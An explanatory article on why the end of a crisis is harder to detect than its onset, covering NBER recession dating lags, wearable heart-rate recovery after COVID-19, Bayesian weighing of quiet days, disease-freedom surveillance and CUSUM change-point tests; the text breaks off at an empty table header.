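# Detecting the end of a crisis: why it is harder than detecting the onset, and how to declare an all-clear

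## What it means for a crisis to be over

A crisis is a period in which something people monitor, such as the number of infections in a district or the output of an economy, leaves its normal range, and the people responsible adopt special rules until the trouble passes. Health ministries, volcano observatories and hospital staff have to recognise both when a crisis starts and when it has ended, and the second decision is often slower. A sick patient and a positive test mark the start of an outbreak, but when it ends, there is only a run of days without new cases, any of which could equally be part of a lull.

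The *baseline* is the normal range of the monitored quantity outside a crisis. An *alarm* is a declaration that a crisis has begun. An *all-clear* is a declaration that the crisis is over and that the authorities can lift the *emergency measures*, the special rules or actions in force during it. A *false alarm* is an alarm when there is no crisis, and a *false all-clear* is an all-clear while the danger persists. *Detection delay* is the time between a real change and its declaration. Shortening it usually means more errors. An official who waits for another month of data will make fewer mistakes, but if the crisis had already ended, the emergency measures will have run a month longer than necessary.

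### Three events that people call the end

To measure the delay in detecting the end of a crisis, one must first define that end. Suppose a river floods a town after its levee breaks. The water crests on the third day and begins to fall, and two weeks later the river is back within its banks. The levee still has a hole in it, so the next heavy rain will flood the same streets. Residents might reasonably say the flood ended when the water began to fall, when the river returned to its banks, or when engineers later closed the breach.

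The crest is a *turning point*, after which things stop getting worse. To identify it, an observer needs readings from before and after the crest, with enough afterward to rule out a brief dip before a second rise. The observer doesn't need to know the river's normal level, because a turning point depends only on the direction of change.

A *return to baseline* means that a measure is back near its normal level. Showing this requires a record from before the crisis, a decision about how close to normal is close enough, and some correction for ordinary variation such as the season. It also assumes that the old baseline still applies. A flood can cut a new channel that leaves the river permanently higher at the town's gauge, and an official who waits for the old reading would then never declare the flood over. The opposite mistake is to adopt recent readings as the new baseline too soon, while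 they still reflect the crisis.

The *removal of the danger* means that no recurrence of the same trouble is coming. A river gauge can't establish this, because a calm river gives the same reading whether the levee is sound or broken. The evidence has to come from inspecting the cause, or from a quiet period long enough that any remaining danger would probably have caused more trouble. The danger can be removed before or after the flood recedes, since a crew may close the breach while the streets are still under water.

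An all-clear asserts the last of these, because it tells people that they can safely drop their precautions. A statement that the worst has passed may be accurate and still become a false all-clear if people take it to mean that they no longer need those precautions.

### How long it takes to declare the end of a US recession

Recessions in the United States are a useful example with measured delays, because one body dates the start and end of each recession and publishes the day it announced each date. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, set up its Business Cycle Dating Committee in 1978. The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It identifies the peak, the month when activity is highest before the decline, and the trough, the month when activity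 is lowest before a sustained rise. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the number of months between each turning point and its announcement.

| Recession | Peak | Months until announcement | Trough | Months until announcement | Extra months for the trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 | 7 |
| 1981–82 | July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 | 2 |
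| 1990–91 | July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 | 12 |
| 2001 | March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 | 12 |
| 2007–09 | December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 | 3 |
| 2020 | February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 | 11 |
| Mean | | 7.3 | | 15.2 | 7.8 |

In each of the six recessions, the committee took longer to announce the trough than the peak, on average about twice as long. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because peaks and troughs are both turning points. The difference therefore does not come from comparing the first month of decline with a full recovery.

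Twelve announcements are too few to support a much stronger conclusion than that. If either lag were equally likely to be the longer one in each recession, all six recessions would fall the same way about 3 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The size of the gap is far less certain than its direction, since it ranges from two months to twelve. The cases are also not independent, because they all come from one country and one committee, which the economist Robert Hall chaired for its first 46 years.

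Part of the lag is deliberate. The committee has no fixed timing rule, and it waits until it has no doubt that a turning point has occurred and until the statistical agencies have made their standard revisions. In the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 12, 2010* (2010), the committee reported that most indicators had turned up, but it called a decision on the trough "premature" because many of the figures were preliminary. Five months later, after two rounds of revisions to the national accounts, it named June 2009 as the trough.

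Revisions can be large enough to justify some patience. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) describes an annual revision that lowered estimates of US industrial and manufacturing production, relative to January 2025, by about 1.4 percentage points, while the estimate of quarterly GDP growth rose. An observer who relied on the first figures would have had a different picture of the economy's direction.

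Ambiguous data cannot explain the whole delay, however. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021), all of the employment and production indicators that the committee considered pointed clearly to April 2020 as the trough, yet the announcement came 15 months after that date. The committee had also decided that any new downturn would count as a separate recession, citing the length and strength of the recovery so far, and it could establish the length only by waiting.

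It is less clear why this caution delays the announcement of troughs more than that of peaks. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* describes nearly the same policy for both, which is to wait until the committee is confident that a recession has occurred or that an expansion is under way. The committee may take longer to become confident when a recovery is weak. The two longest lags, 21 and 20 months, followed the troughs of 1991 and 2001, and after both the labour market kept deteriorating for more than a year. But in 2020 employment hit bottom in the same month as everything else, and the lag was still 15 months. Six recessions are too few to determine how much of the delay was due to the evidence and how much was the committee's choice.

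The committee writes a historical chronology and does not try to give warnings, which is another reason not to treat these lags as the shortest possible. It announced the July 1990 peak in April 1991, a month after the recession had reached its trough, and it announced the February 2020 peak when that recession was also over, so neither announcement would have been useful as a warning. A forecaster willing to accept more errors than the committee could presumably identify both the start and the end of a recession sooner.

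### What a trough leaves open

The economy may still be far from normal when the committee dates a trough. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010) states that the committee did not conclude that the economy had returned to normal capacity. In the second quarter of 2010, the average of the two broadest measures of activity, gross domestic product and gross domestic income, was 3.1 percent above its low but still 1.3 percent below its earlier peak.

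The indicators stopped declining at different times. Industrial production and real sales bottomed out in June 2009, and personal income excluding government transfers in October. Payroll employment at first appeared to bottom out in December, but based on later data the NBER now places its low eight months after the June trough. The unemployment rate kept rising until October 2009. A factory manager and someone looking for work could have used official statistics to give different dates for the end of the same recession.

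The return to earlier levels took much longer. Personal income excluding transfers did not exceed its previous peak until July 2011, and payroll employment did not until May 2014, almost five years after the trough. By the committee's definitions, the economy was in expansion throughout, because recession and expansion refer to the direction of activity, not its level.

May 2014 is only one possible date for the return to baseline. An economy normally grows, so regaining its old peak is easier than regaining the path it would have followed without the recession. The NBER mentions both standards and notes that either can take a long time to reach. If a recession permanently damages the growth path, the economy can regain its old peak without ever returning to the path it was on before. Anyone who then declares a return to baseline has to say which baseline they mean.

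The recession of 1980 shows that a trough is a poor guide to the danger ahead. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 8, 1981* (1981) identified July 1980 as the trough. The committee had waited a year, and by then most major indicators were close to or above their previous highs. Six months later, the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 6, 1982* (1982) dated the start of the next recession to July 1981, the same month in which the committee had declared the previous one over.

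The committee was right that activity stopped falling in July 1980, and it reaffirmed that date in 1982. But a company that dropped its precautions because of the July announcement would have acted on a false all-clear. Under the chronology's rules, a second decline counts as a new recession if the upturn before it was long and strong enough. This keeps the historical record tidy but is less comfort to a household that loses its income twice in two years. For anyone deciding whether to lift emergency measures, whether the trouble will come back matters more than whether it would count as a new recession.

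### A fast rise and a slow return: heart rate after COVID-19

The recession table reflects the behaviour of a committee as well as that of an economy. Data from smartwatches and fitness bands involve no committee. These devices record a person's resting heart rate every day, often for months before an illness, so researchers can compare each person with their own baseline.

Radin, Quer and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Prolonged Physiological and Behavioral Changes Associated With COVID-19 Infection*, compared 234 symptomatic people who tested positive for COVID-19 with 641 symptomatic people who tested negative. In the positive group, resting heart rate first dipped, then rose above baseline and on average returned to it 79 days after the first symptoms. Sleep returned to normal after 24 days and daily steps after 32. In 32 people, or 13.7 percent of the group, heart rate remained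 more than five beats per minute above baseline and had not returned after 133 days, where the published curves stop. The 79-day average therefore combines very different recoveries, some of which had no recorded end.

A larger study, *Occurrence of Relative Bradycardia and Relative Tachycardia in Individuals Diagnosed With COVID-19* (Natarajan, Su and Heneghan, 2022), analysed data from 7,200 Fitbit users who reported a positive test. In mild cases, average heart rate first peaked two to three days after symptoms began, fell to a minimum at about day 13, peaked again at about day 28, and settled at baseline only around day 112. The return to baseline was also slow after influenza, which followed a similar course and took about 71 days.

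The dip could be mistaken for recovery. At its lowest point, the average for men was almost exactly at baseline and the average for women was 1.75 percent below it. Anyone who declared recovery at the first normal reading would have done so within two weeks, before the second rise, which lasted longer than the first and, among women, was just as high.

The baseline can also change with the season. Average resting heart rate in the United States varies by about two beats per minute over the year, and is highest in early January and lowest in late July. Someone who falls ill in autumn could therefore look unrecovered in January only because of the season. Natarajan and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the seasonal pattern of 1,000 users who had reported no positive test.

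In *Wearable data reveals distinct characteristics of individuals with persistent symptoms*, Ledebur, Wiedermann and colleagues (2025) found that 50 people in Germany with lasting fatigue and shortness of breath already had higher heart rates before they were infected, by an average of 2.37 beats per minute compared with infected people who had no lasting symptoms. Measured against the comparison group's average, they would have seemed unrecovered before they fell ill. The researchers put the return to baseline at 15 to 18 days, far earlier than the American studies did, but their figure marks the end of the early dip. They also took their baseline from the seven days before the positive test, when some participants may already have been ill.

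An illness can continue after one measure has returned to normal. Radin, Vogel and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term changes in wearable sensor data*, followed people for up to a year and compared those with long COVID, defined as symptoms lasting 30 days or more, with those whose symptoms cleared sooner. Heart rate stayed above baseline for an average of 133 days in the long COVID group and 71 days in the other. Yet the long COVID group's steps returned to normal after 17 days and their sleep after 14, when everyone in the group, by definition, still had symptoms. The figures are rough because participants reported their own symptoms, people with lasting illness may have been more likely to answer the survey, and the analysis did not correct for season. Even so, the gap is wide enough that someone tracking only steps would have dated the long COVID group's recovery months earlier than someone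 tracking only heart rate.

### Possible sources of the asymmetry

Several mechanisms could make the end of a crisis slower to detect than its onset, and more than one may be at work in the same crisis. A lack of signals is often weak evidence that the danger has passed, because a danger can persist without anyone recording a sign of it. Many crises begin abruptly but fade gradually, so there is no sudden change in the data to mark the end. Emergency measures may suppress the signs of a danger that would return if the measures were lifted. A false all-clear can do far more harm than a late one, so the people in charge may set a stricter standard for the end than for the start. The recorded end dates of past crises are also often unreliable, which makes it hard to learn from them what an ending looks like.

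## Weighing silence as evidence

A quiet day is stronger evidence that a crisis is over when an ongoing crisis would have been more likely to produce a signal that day. That chance is usually low, so an official needs many quiet days to learn as much as one signal would have shown. The official can calculate how many using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

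### What one quiet day is worth

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If there is a 75 percent chance that a crisis is over and a 25 percent chance that it continues, the odds that it is over are 3 to 1. A new observation changes them as follows:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Here, the *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable it is if the danger is over than if the danger is ongoing. An observation that is equally probable in both cases has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

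A monitor's *detection probability* is the chance that an ongoing danger produces a recorded signal in a given period. Suppose this is 20 percent per day, and the monitor records a signal by mistake on 1 percent of days after the danger has ended. A signal is then 20 times as likely if the danger is ongoing, so one signal multiplies the odds of danger by 20. A day without a signal has a probability of 80 percent if the danger is ongoing and 99 percent if it is over, so it multiplies the odds that the danger is over by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24.

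The factors for successive quiet days multiply, and after 14 days they come to just under 20, so it takes about two weeks of silence to match the evidence in one signal. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50 percent chance that the danger was over would by then put it at 95 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent would have reached only 83 percent. One new signal on the fifteenth day would return both of them almost to where they started.

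A weaker monitor makes the wait longer. If the detection probability falls to 10 percent, each quiet day multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so reaching the same factor of 20 takes about 31 days. This probability can fall while the danger stays the same, for instance when clinics under-report cases or when emergency measures suppress the signs.

The asymmetry disappears if the monitor is good enough. A quiet day and a signal carry equal weight when the chance of a signal on a dangerous day and the chance of one on a safe day add up to 100 percent. Above that sum, the quiet day carries more. If a monitor records a signal on 99 percent of dangerous days and 5 percent of safe ones, a signal multiplies the odds of danger by about 20, but a quiet day multiplies the odds of safety by 95. A gauge that shows whether a river is above its banks comes close to this, since high water is visible for as long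 as it lasts. In the example with 20 and 1 percent, the sum is only 21 percent, so silence there is weak evidence of safety.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

This slogan is popular among statisticians, but taken literally it contradicts the arithmetic above. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined it using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation supports whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. His main example was the search for fossils intermediate in form between two living species. Finding one would support the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, because such a find is more probable if they do.

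Failing to find such a fossil must therefore count against common ancestry. The probabilities of finding and not finding it add up to one, so a hypothesis that makes the find more probable must make the failure less probable. Likewise, anyone who treats a signal from the monitor as evidence of danger must, to be consistent, treat a quiet day as evidence, however slight, of safety. Sober concluded that the slogan is false as worded, but defensible if it means that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

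Sober's milder version is right for a single quiet day, with its factor of 1.24, but misleading for a long run of quiet days, because weak evidence accumulates. An official who dismissed each quiet day because it proved almost nothing would never declare an all-clear.

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, defends the slogan on different grounds. He accepts that a failed search is evidence, but he argues that people can't agree on how strong it is. Its strength depends on how probable the failure would be if the intermediate creature had existed, and scientists disagree about where the creature lived, how often its remains fossilized, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. They will agree that the failed search counts against the creature's existence, but they can't tell from this whether it probably never existed or they haven't looked hard enough. A successful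 search avoids this difficulty because a creature that never existed can't leave a fossil, so a find settles the matter whatever anyone thought the chances were.

Officials can disagree widely about how much a quiet monitor should reassure them. After 14 quiet days, an official who puts the daily detection probability at 20 percent multiplies the odds of safety by nearly 20, while a colleague who puts it at 10 percent multiplies them by 3.8. Both have seen the same data, and they can't learn from more quiet days which estimate is right.

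Strevens admits that his version of the slogan may go too far, since it implies that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence unless the search covers every possible place. His objection is also less of a problem for monitors than for fossils, because people can often measure a monitor's detection probability. They can count the share of days during the confirmed crisis on which it recorded a signal, or plant test cases and see how many it detects. Without such a measurement, Strevens's objection stands, and an official who quotes a precise probability that the danger is over is relying on a guess about the monitor's detection probability.

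### Silence from a dead monitor

Strevens sets aside cases in which no search took place. If the expedition's truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields, the lack of fossils is not evidence of anything. But the person at home may not know that the truck broke down, just as an official looking at a blank screen may not know whether the sensor still works.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the monitor in the example has been dead since the quiet began. A dead monitor records nothing whether or not the danger is over. The probability of *n* quiet days is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99ⁿ if the danger is over and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80ⁿ if it is ongoing, and the likelihood ratio is the first expression divided by the second. The table shows how much an unbroken run of quiet days multiplies the odds that the danger is over.

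| Quiet days | 20 percent detection | 10 percent detection | 20 percent detection, 5 percent chance of a dead monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| 27 | 315 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| 60 | 357,000 | 304 | 11.4 |

On the first day, the possible fault makes almost no difference. By day 14 it has halved the silence's value as evidence. The ratio peaks at about 14.8 around day 27, so no length of silence reaches the factor of 20 that a single signal provides in the other direction.

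This is because a working monitor would almost certainly have recorded an ongoing danger by then. Its chance of missing one for 27 days is about a quarter of one percent. If the danger is still there, the monitor has therefore probably failed, and further quiet days can't rule that out. After the peak the ratio declines, because a working monitor gives a false alarm about once in 100 days even when there is no danger. The longer it goes without one, the more the silence suggests a fault, whether or not the danger has passed.

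Even without mistaken signals, the ratio could never exceed one divided by the probability that the monitor is dead, or 20 in this case. Silence can multiply the odds by 100 only for someone who is more than 99 percent sure that the monitor works, however long the silence lasts. The table's figure of 357,000 is calculated correctly, but only someone with practically no doubt about the equipment could use it.

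Responders should prove that a monitor works before counting its silence as evidence. If a test lowers the chance of a failed monitor from 5 percent to 1 percent, the evidence from the quiet days reaches a factor of 20 on day 16. The test should follow the same path as a real signal, from the sensor to the person who reads the report, because a fault anywhere along that path also produces silence. A successful test at the end of a quiet month shows that the monitor worked all month only if a failed monitor cannot recover. If it can, someone has to test it throughout the month.

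### Quiet days that are not independent

Multiplying by 1.24 for each quiet day assumes that the days are independent, meaning that once we know whether the danger is ongoing, yesterday's silence doesn't change the probability of silence today. But many dangers come in bursts with lulls between them, so one quiet day makes another more probable even while the danger is ongoing.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the monitor is either active on all seven days of a week or quiet on all seven, and that an ongoing danger still makes 20 percent of weeks active. After the first quiet day of a week, the other six add no evidence. Two quiet weeks then multiply the odds of safety by 1.24 twice, or 1.5 altogether, whereas the daily calculation would have multiplied them by nearly 20. Reaching 20 would take about 14 quiet weeks.

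Dependence can also make silence stronger evidence. A danger that produced a signal exactly every fifth day would have the same average rate of 20 percent, but five quiet days in a row would rule it out. The average rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how long to wait. The gaps between earlier signals in the same crisis are more informative. If several of those gaps were longer than the current quiet spell, the silence gives little reason to think the crisis is over.

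A failed monitor is the worst case of dependence between quiet days, because a single fault explains all of them. A second monitor helps only if the same fault wouldn't disable it too. Two sensors on the same power supply, for example, will both go quiet when the supply fails.

### The rule of three

The detection probability is often unknown, but one can still ask which signal rates the silence rules out. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives a simple rule for doctors. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, one can be 95 percent confident that the risk is at most about 3/*n*.

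If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5 percent, because any higher value would make seeing no events less likely than that. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

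*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular disaster can exclude a risk above 1 percent, but has not shown that the risk is zero.

After 30 quiet days, the 95 percent upper bound on the daily chance of a signal is about 3/30, or 10 percent (more precisely, 9.5). Such a run is hard to reconcile with an ongoing danger that produces signals on 20 percent of days, because the chance of 30 quiet days would be about one in 800. But if the danger produces signals on only 5 percent of days, 30 quiet days would occur 21 percent of the time, and an official who declared an all-clear after every such run would often be wrong.

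The bound limits the rate of recorded signals, so the 95 percent is not the probability that the danger is over. Calculating that would also require a prior probability and an estimate of how often an ongoing danger produces signals. A monitor that has stopped working also records no signals, and the bound cannot rule out that failure.

Some statisticians object to combining several of the rule's upper bounds. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the result is more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent implies. Suppose that ten districts have each had no signal in the past 30 days. The rule gives each district an upper bound of 10 percent per day, and if the districts are independent, ten risks of that size imply a 65 percent chance of a signal somewhere tomorrow. But the ten districts together have also had 30 days without a signal, so applying the rule to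 them as a group gives an upper bound of 10 percent.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly for Bayesian estimates that use everything known beforehand, such as how similar cases turned out. A cautious upper bound can distort a later decision if someone treats it as the best estimate. Starting from ignorance also causes difficulty, because there is more than one way to represent it. With only 30 quiet days of data, a prior that treats all daily signal rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1 in 32, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about half that, 1 in 62.

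### How veterinarians show that a disease is absent

Countries that export cattle have to persuade their trading partners that certain infections are absent from their herds, so veterinary epidemiologists have worked for four decades on how to weigh a lack of detected cases as evidence. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Certainty would require a perfect test of every animal, which is impossible. For classical scrapie, a sheep and goat disease with a long incubation period and no test for live animals, the European Union has dropped the legal category of a "free" country. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that a country can now be recognized only as having a "negligible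 risk".

The calculation starts with a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection that the surveillance should be able to find. Epidemiologists assume that the infection is present at that level and ask how likely they would be to detect at least one case. The result is the sensitivity of the surveillance, which plays the part of the detection probability. For a sample of *n* animals,

surveillance sensitivity = 1 − (1 − design prevalence × test sensitivity)ⁿ

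With a design prevalence of 1 percent and a perfect test, testing 300 animals gives a sensitivity of 95 percent, in agreement with the rule of three. A test that misses one infected animal in ten lowers this to 93 percent. Design prevalence matters much more. At 0.1 percent, a perfect test on the same 300 animals would detect the infection only 26 percent of the time.

Bayes' rule then turns the sensitivity into a probability of freedom. *P* is the probability of infection before the survey, *S* is the surveillance sensitivity, and no test has found a case:

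probability of freedom = (1 − *P*) / [(1 − *P*) + *P* × (1 − *S*)]

This is the odds rule again, with a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *S*). Vets investigate every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it, so the calculation assumes that no mistaken signal survives and sets the numerator to 1. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea* applies the formula to Danish dairy herds, using a design prevalence of 0.2 percent of herds for the claim that infection is rare and 0.02 percent for the claim that Denmark is free of it.

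Like the quiet-day example, the formula assumes independence, but farm animals violate this assumption because they live in herds. Suppose the disease infects every animal in 1 percent of herds and none elsewhere. Testing one animal in each of 300 herds will detect it 95 percent of the time, but testing 30 animals in each of ten herds will detect it less than 10 percent of the time. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* introduced scenario trees, which epidemiologists use to account for such structure. A tree divides the population into groups with different risks and traces the steps by which an infected animal could be detected. It also shows where extra tests would help most, which is usually in the groups where infection is most likely.

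However, the numbers in the tree must come from outside the surveillance data. Meletis and colleagues point out that if a country is free of the disease, its data will contain no infected animals and so can't be used to estimate how often the system detects them. If an infection appears and dies out unnoticed, nobody will find out that the assumed sensitivity was too high. This is a practical case of Strevens's objection, and the best defence is evidence from places or periods in which the disease was present.

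*An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) used a scenario tree to assess polio monitoring in Australia. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, and only about one in 200 causes paralysis. Health authorities look for children with sudden limp paralysis and test their stool for the virus. The system detects an infected child only if the infection causes paralysis, a doctor reports it, someone collects two stool samples in time, and the laboratory finds the virus. The probability of detection is the product of the probabilities of these steps. If one person in 100,000 were infected, or about 200 people nationally, the system would have only an 8.2 percent chance of detecting polio in a given month.

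One quiet month therefore multiplies the odds of freedom by about 1.09. Starting from even odds, Watkins and colleagues calculated a 72 percent probability of freedom after one quiet year and 96.9 percent after five. At a prevalence of one in a million, or about 20 infected people, five quiet years raised the probability only from 50 to 56.5 percent. The World Health Organization (WHO) requires three years without wild poliovirus, with adequate surveillance, before it certifies a country as polio-free. On the Australian figures, three quiet years would give a 93 percent probability of freedom at the higher prevalence and 54 percent at the lower.

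Waiting longer eventually stops raising the probability of freedom from infection, because travellers can bring the virus back. A month without a detection in 2001 is no evidence against a virus that arrived in 2004, so older months count for less as time passes. The remaining probability of infection settles near the monthly chance of reintroduction divided by the monthly sensitivity. With the researchers' figures of 0.28 percent and 8.4 percent, this is about 3 percent, so the probability of freedom never rises much above 97 percent. A more sensitive system raises that limit and reaches it sooner. If every state had met the WHO's targets for reporting paralysis and collecting samples, monthly sensitivity would have been 23.8 percent, and one year without a detection would have given a 95 percent probability of freedom.

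The WHO's reporting target for paralysis is also a routine test of whether polio surveillance is working. Paralysis has other causes, so a working system should find at least one case unrelated to polio each year for every 100,000 children under 15. If these reports stop, a lack of polio reports is little evidence that polio is absent. Australia as a whole nearly met the target between 2000 and 2005, but Western Australia reported less than half the expected number of cases.

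A surveillance system can do well on this test and still fail at a later step. The Northern Territory reported more than twice the required rate of paralysis, but none of its cases had adequate stool samples, and its surveillance was an estimated 9 percent as sensitive as it would have been if it had met the WHO's standards. Across the country, only 29 percent of reported cases had adequate samples, against a target of 80 percent.

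Watkins and colleagues list the long absence of polio among the reasons why Australian doctors under-reported paralysis. A long silence can thus lower the probability of detecting a case, and anyone who keeps using the original figure will then overestimate how strongly each further quiet month suggests that the crisis is over.

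## Detecting a return to baseline with change-point tests

The odds calculation for quiet days assumes that the danger was either present or absent throughout the quiet spell. An official can't assume this during a crisis, because the danger may have ended three weeks ago or only yesterday. A *change-point* is the moment when the process behind a series of observations changes. Statisticians test for one by evaluating every possible date and updating the result with each new observation.

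Most research on change-point tests concerns detecting the start of a crisis. According to *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018), the classical theory assumes that the change is permanent, so there is no end to detect. Some researchers have since studied temporary changes, but some of that work still aims to detect the change before it ends and counts a later detection as a miss. To detect the end of a crisis, one can take a test designed for the start and swap the roles of normal and crisis conditions.

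### Testing for the onset and then for the end

The *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a test that adds up evidence for a change, never falls below zero, and declares the change at a set threshold. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it, and its rule fits on one line:

statistic today = max(0, statistic yesterday + evidence from today's observation)

The evidence is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation after the change divided by its probability before the change. Taking logarithms lets us add evidence instead of multiplying odds. One unit of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

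Suppose a clinic sees an average of 0.2 cases of a disease a day in normal times and 2 a day in a crisis. Suppose also that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady rate. A day with *x* cases then adds this much evidence for a crisis:

2.30*x* − 1.8

The 2.30 is the logarithm of 10, the ratio of the two rates, and the 1.8 is the difference between the rates. A day without cases therefore subtracts 1.8, a day with one case adds 0.5, and a day with three adds 5.1. To test for the end of the crisis, the clinic reverses the signs and starts again from zero. The table applies both tests to 17 days of invented counts, each with a threshold of 6.9.

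| Day | True state | Cases | Evidence for a change | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | Normal | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Normal | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | Normal | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | Crisis | 2 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | Crisis | 1 | +0.5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | Crisis | 3 | +5.1 | 8.4: alarm |
| 8 | Crisis | 2 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 9 | Crisis | 0 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | Crisis | 3 | −5.1 | 0 |
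| 11 | Crisis | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 12 | Normal | 0 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| 13 | Normal | 0 | +1.8 | 3.6 |
| 14 | Normal | 1 | −0.5 | 3.1 |
| 15 | Normal | 0 | +1.8 | 4.9 |
| 16 | Normal | 0 | +1.8 | 6.7 |
| 17 | Normal | 0 | +1.8 | 8.5: all-clear |

The alarm comes on the third day of the crisis, and the all-clear comes on the sixth day after the crisis ends. The quiet day in the middle of the crisis, day 9, raises the second statistic to 1.8, and the three cases on the next day return it to zero. The floor at zero matters especially for the onset test because, without it, a year of normal days would build up a large negative total that a new crisis would have to cancel before the clinic raised an alarm.

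The statistic can also be used to estimate when the change happened, which is just after it was last at zero. In the table, the onset statistic was last at zero on day 4 and the end statistic on day 11, and both dates are correct. So a clinic that declares an all-clear on day 17 can report that the crisis probably ended on day 11.

The threshold sets the balance between detection delay and false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it much sooner but would also give a false alarm at observation 112.

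### Limiting both kinds of false declaration

Baron and Malov (2021), in *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes*, work out how often either test will be wrong over years of alternating between the two, using a procedure they call a self-correcting CUSUM. As in the table, it runs the onset test until an alarm, restarts from zero with the signs reversed until a "readjustment", and then returns to the onset test.

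The user chooses two limits, α for the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole series and β for the probability of at least one false readjustment. Each limit has its own threshold. For false alarms it is

threshold = log(*M*/α)

where *M* is the average value that *e* raised to the power of the statistic would have at the end of the series if no crisis ever came. The threshold for the end has the same form, with β in place of α and with *M* calculated for a crisis that never ends. In both cases *M* is at most the number of observations plus one. For 1,000 days and a limit of 5 percent, the threshold is therefore no higher than log(1,001/0.05), or 9.9.

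The proof uses Doob's inequality, which says that if a positive quantity holds steady or grows on average, the chance that it ever reaches a given level is at most its average final value divided by that level. The exponential of the CUSUM is such a quantity. Restarting the test from zero can't make the statistic higher than it would have been without the restart, so the same bound covers the whole series. The user doesn't need to know in advance how many crises there will be, or raise the thresholds to allow for them.

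However, the guarantee for the end is weaker than it sounds, because Baron and Malov count a readjustment as false only if the estimated normal period contains no normal observations. Suppose the test gives an all-clear ten days before the crisis ends and raises no new alarm in those ten days. The estimated normal period then includes days that really are normal, so the premature all-clear doesn't count as an error.

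The procedure also assumes that the process will eventually return to its original state, and in its basic form it requires the user to know the distribution of the observations in both states. The second requirement is hard to meet at the onset because nobody has yet seen what the crisis looks like. Baron and Malov suggest estimating the unknown distributions as the data come in and ignoring possible change-points too close to either end of the series, where estimates are unreliable. This delays detection. With 100 days of data and a margin equal to the square root of that number, the test excludes any change in the last ten days. By the end of a crisis, the official has data from both states and may be able to avoid this delay, so in this respect an end is easier to detect than an onset.

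### How the delay depends on the direction of the change

The mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how quickly such a test can respond. Let *g* be the mean time between false declarations when nothing has changed. For large *g*, the average delay, taken over the worst possible history before the change, is about

delay ≈ log *g* / *D*(new‖old)

Here *D* is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new distribution from the old. It is the average evidence that one observation provides for the change once the change has happened:

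*D*(new‖old) = sum over all *x* of new(*x*) × log[new(*x*)/old(*x*)]

For a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum. According to Xie and colleagues, no test with the same *g* can do better than the formula when *g* is large, and the CUSUM with a threshold of log *g* matches it. An asymmetry in the formula therefore comes from the data, not from a poor choice of test.

The divergence generally depends on which distribution is the new one. In the clinic example, a crisis day averages two cases, so it adds an average of 2 × 2.30 − 1.8, or 2.81 units of evidence for the onset. A normal day averages 0.2 cases, so it adds an average of 1.8 − 0.2 × 2.30, or 1.34 units of evidence for the end. If the official accepts one false declaration per 1,000 days, log *g* is 6.9. The formula then gives a delay of about 2.5 days in detecting the onset and 5.2 days in detecting the end.

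| What is monitored | Evidence per day after onset | Delay for onset (days) | Evidence per day after the end | Delay for the end (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
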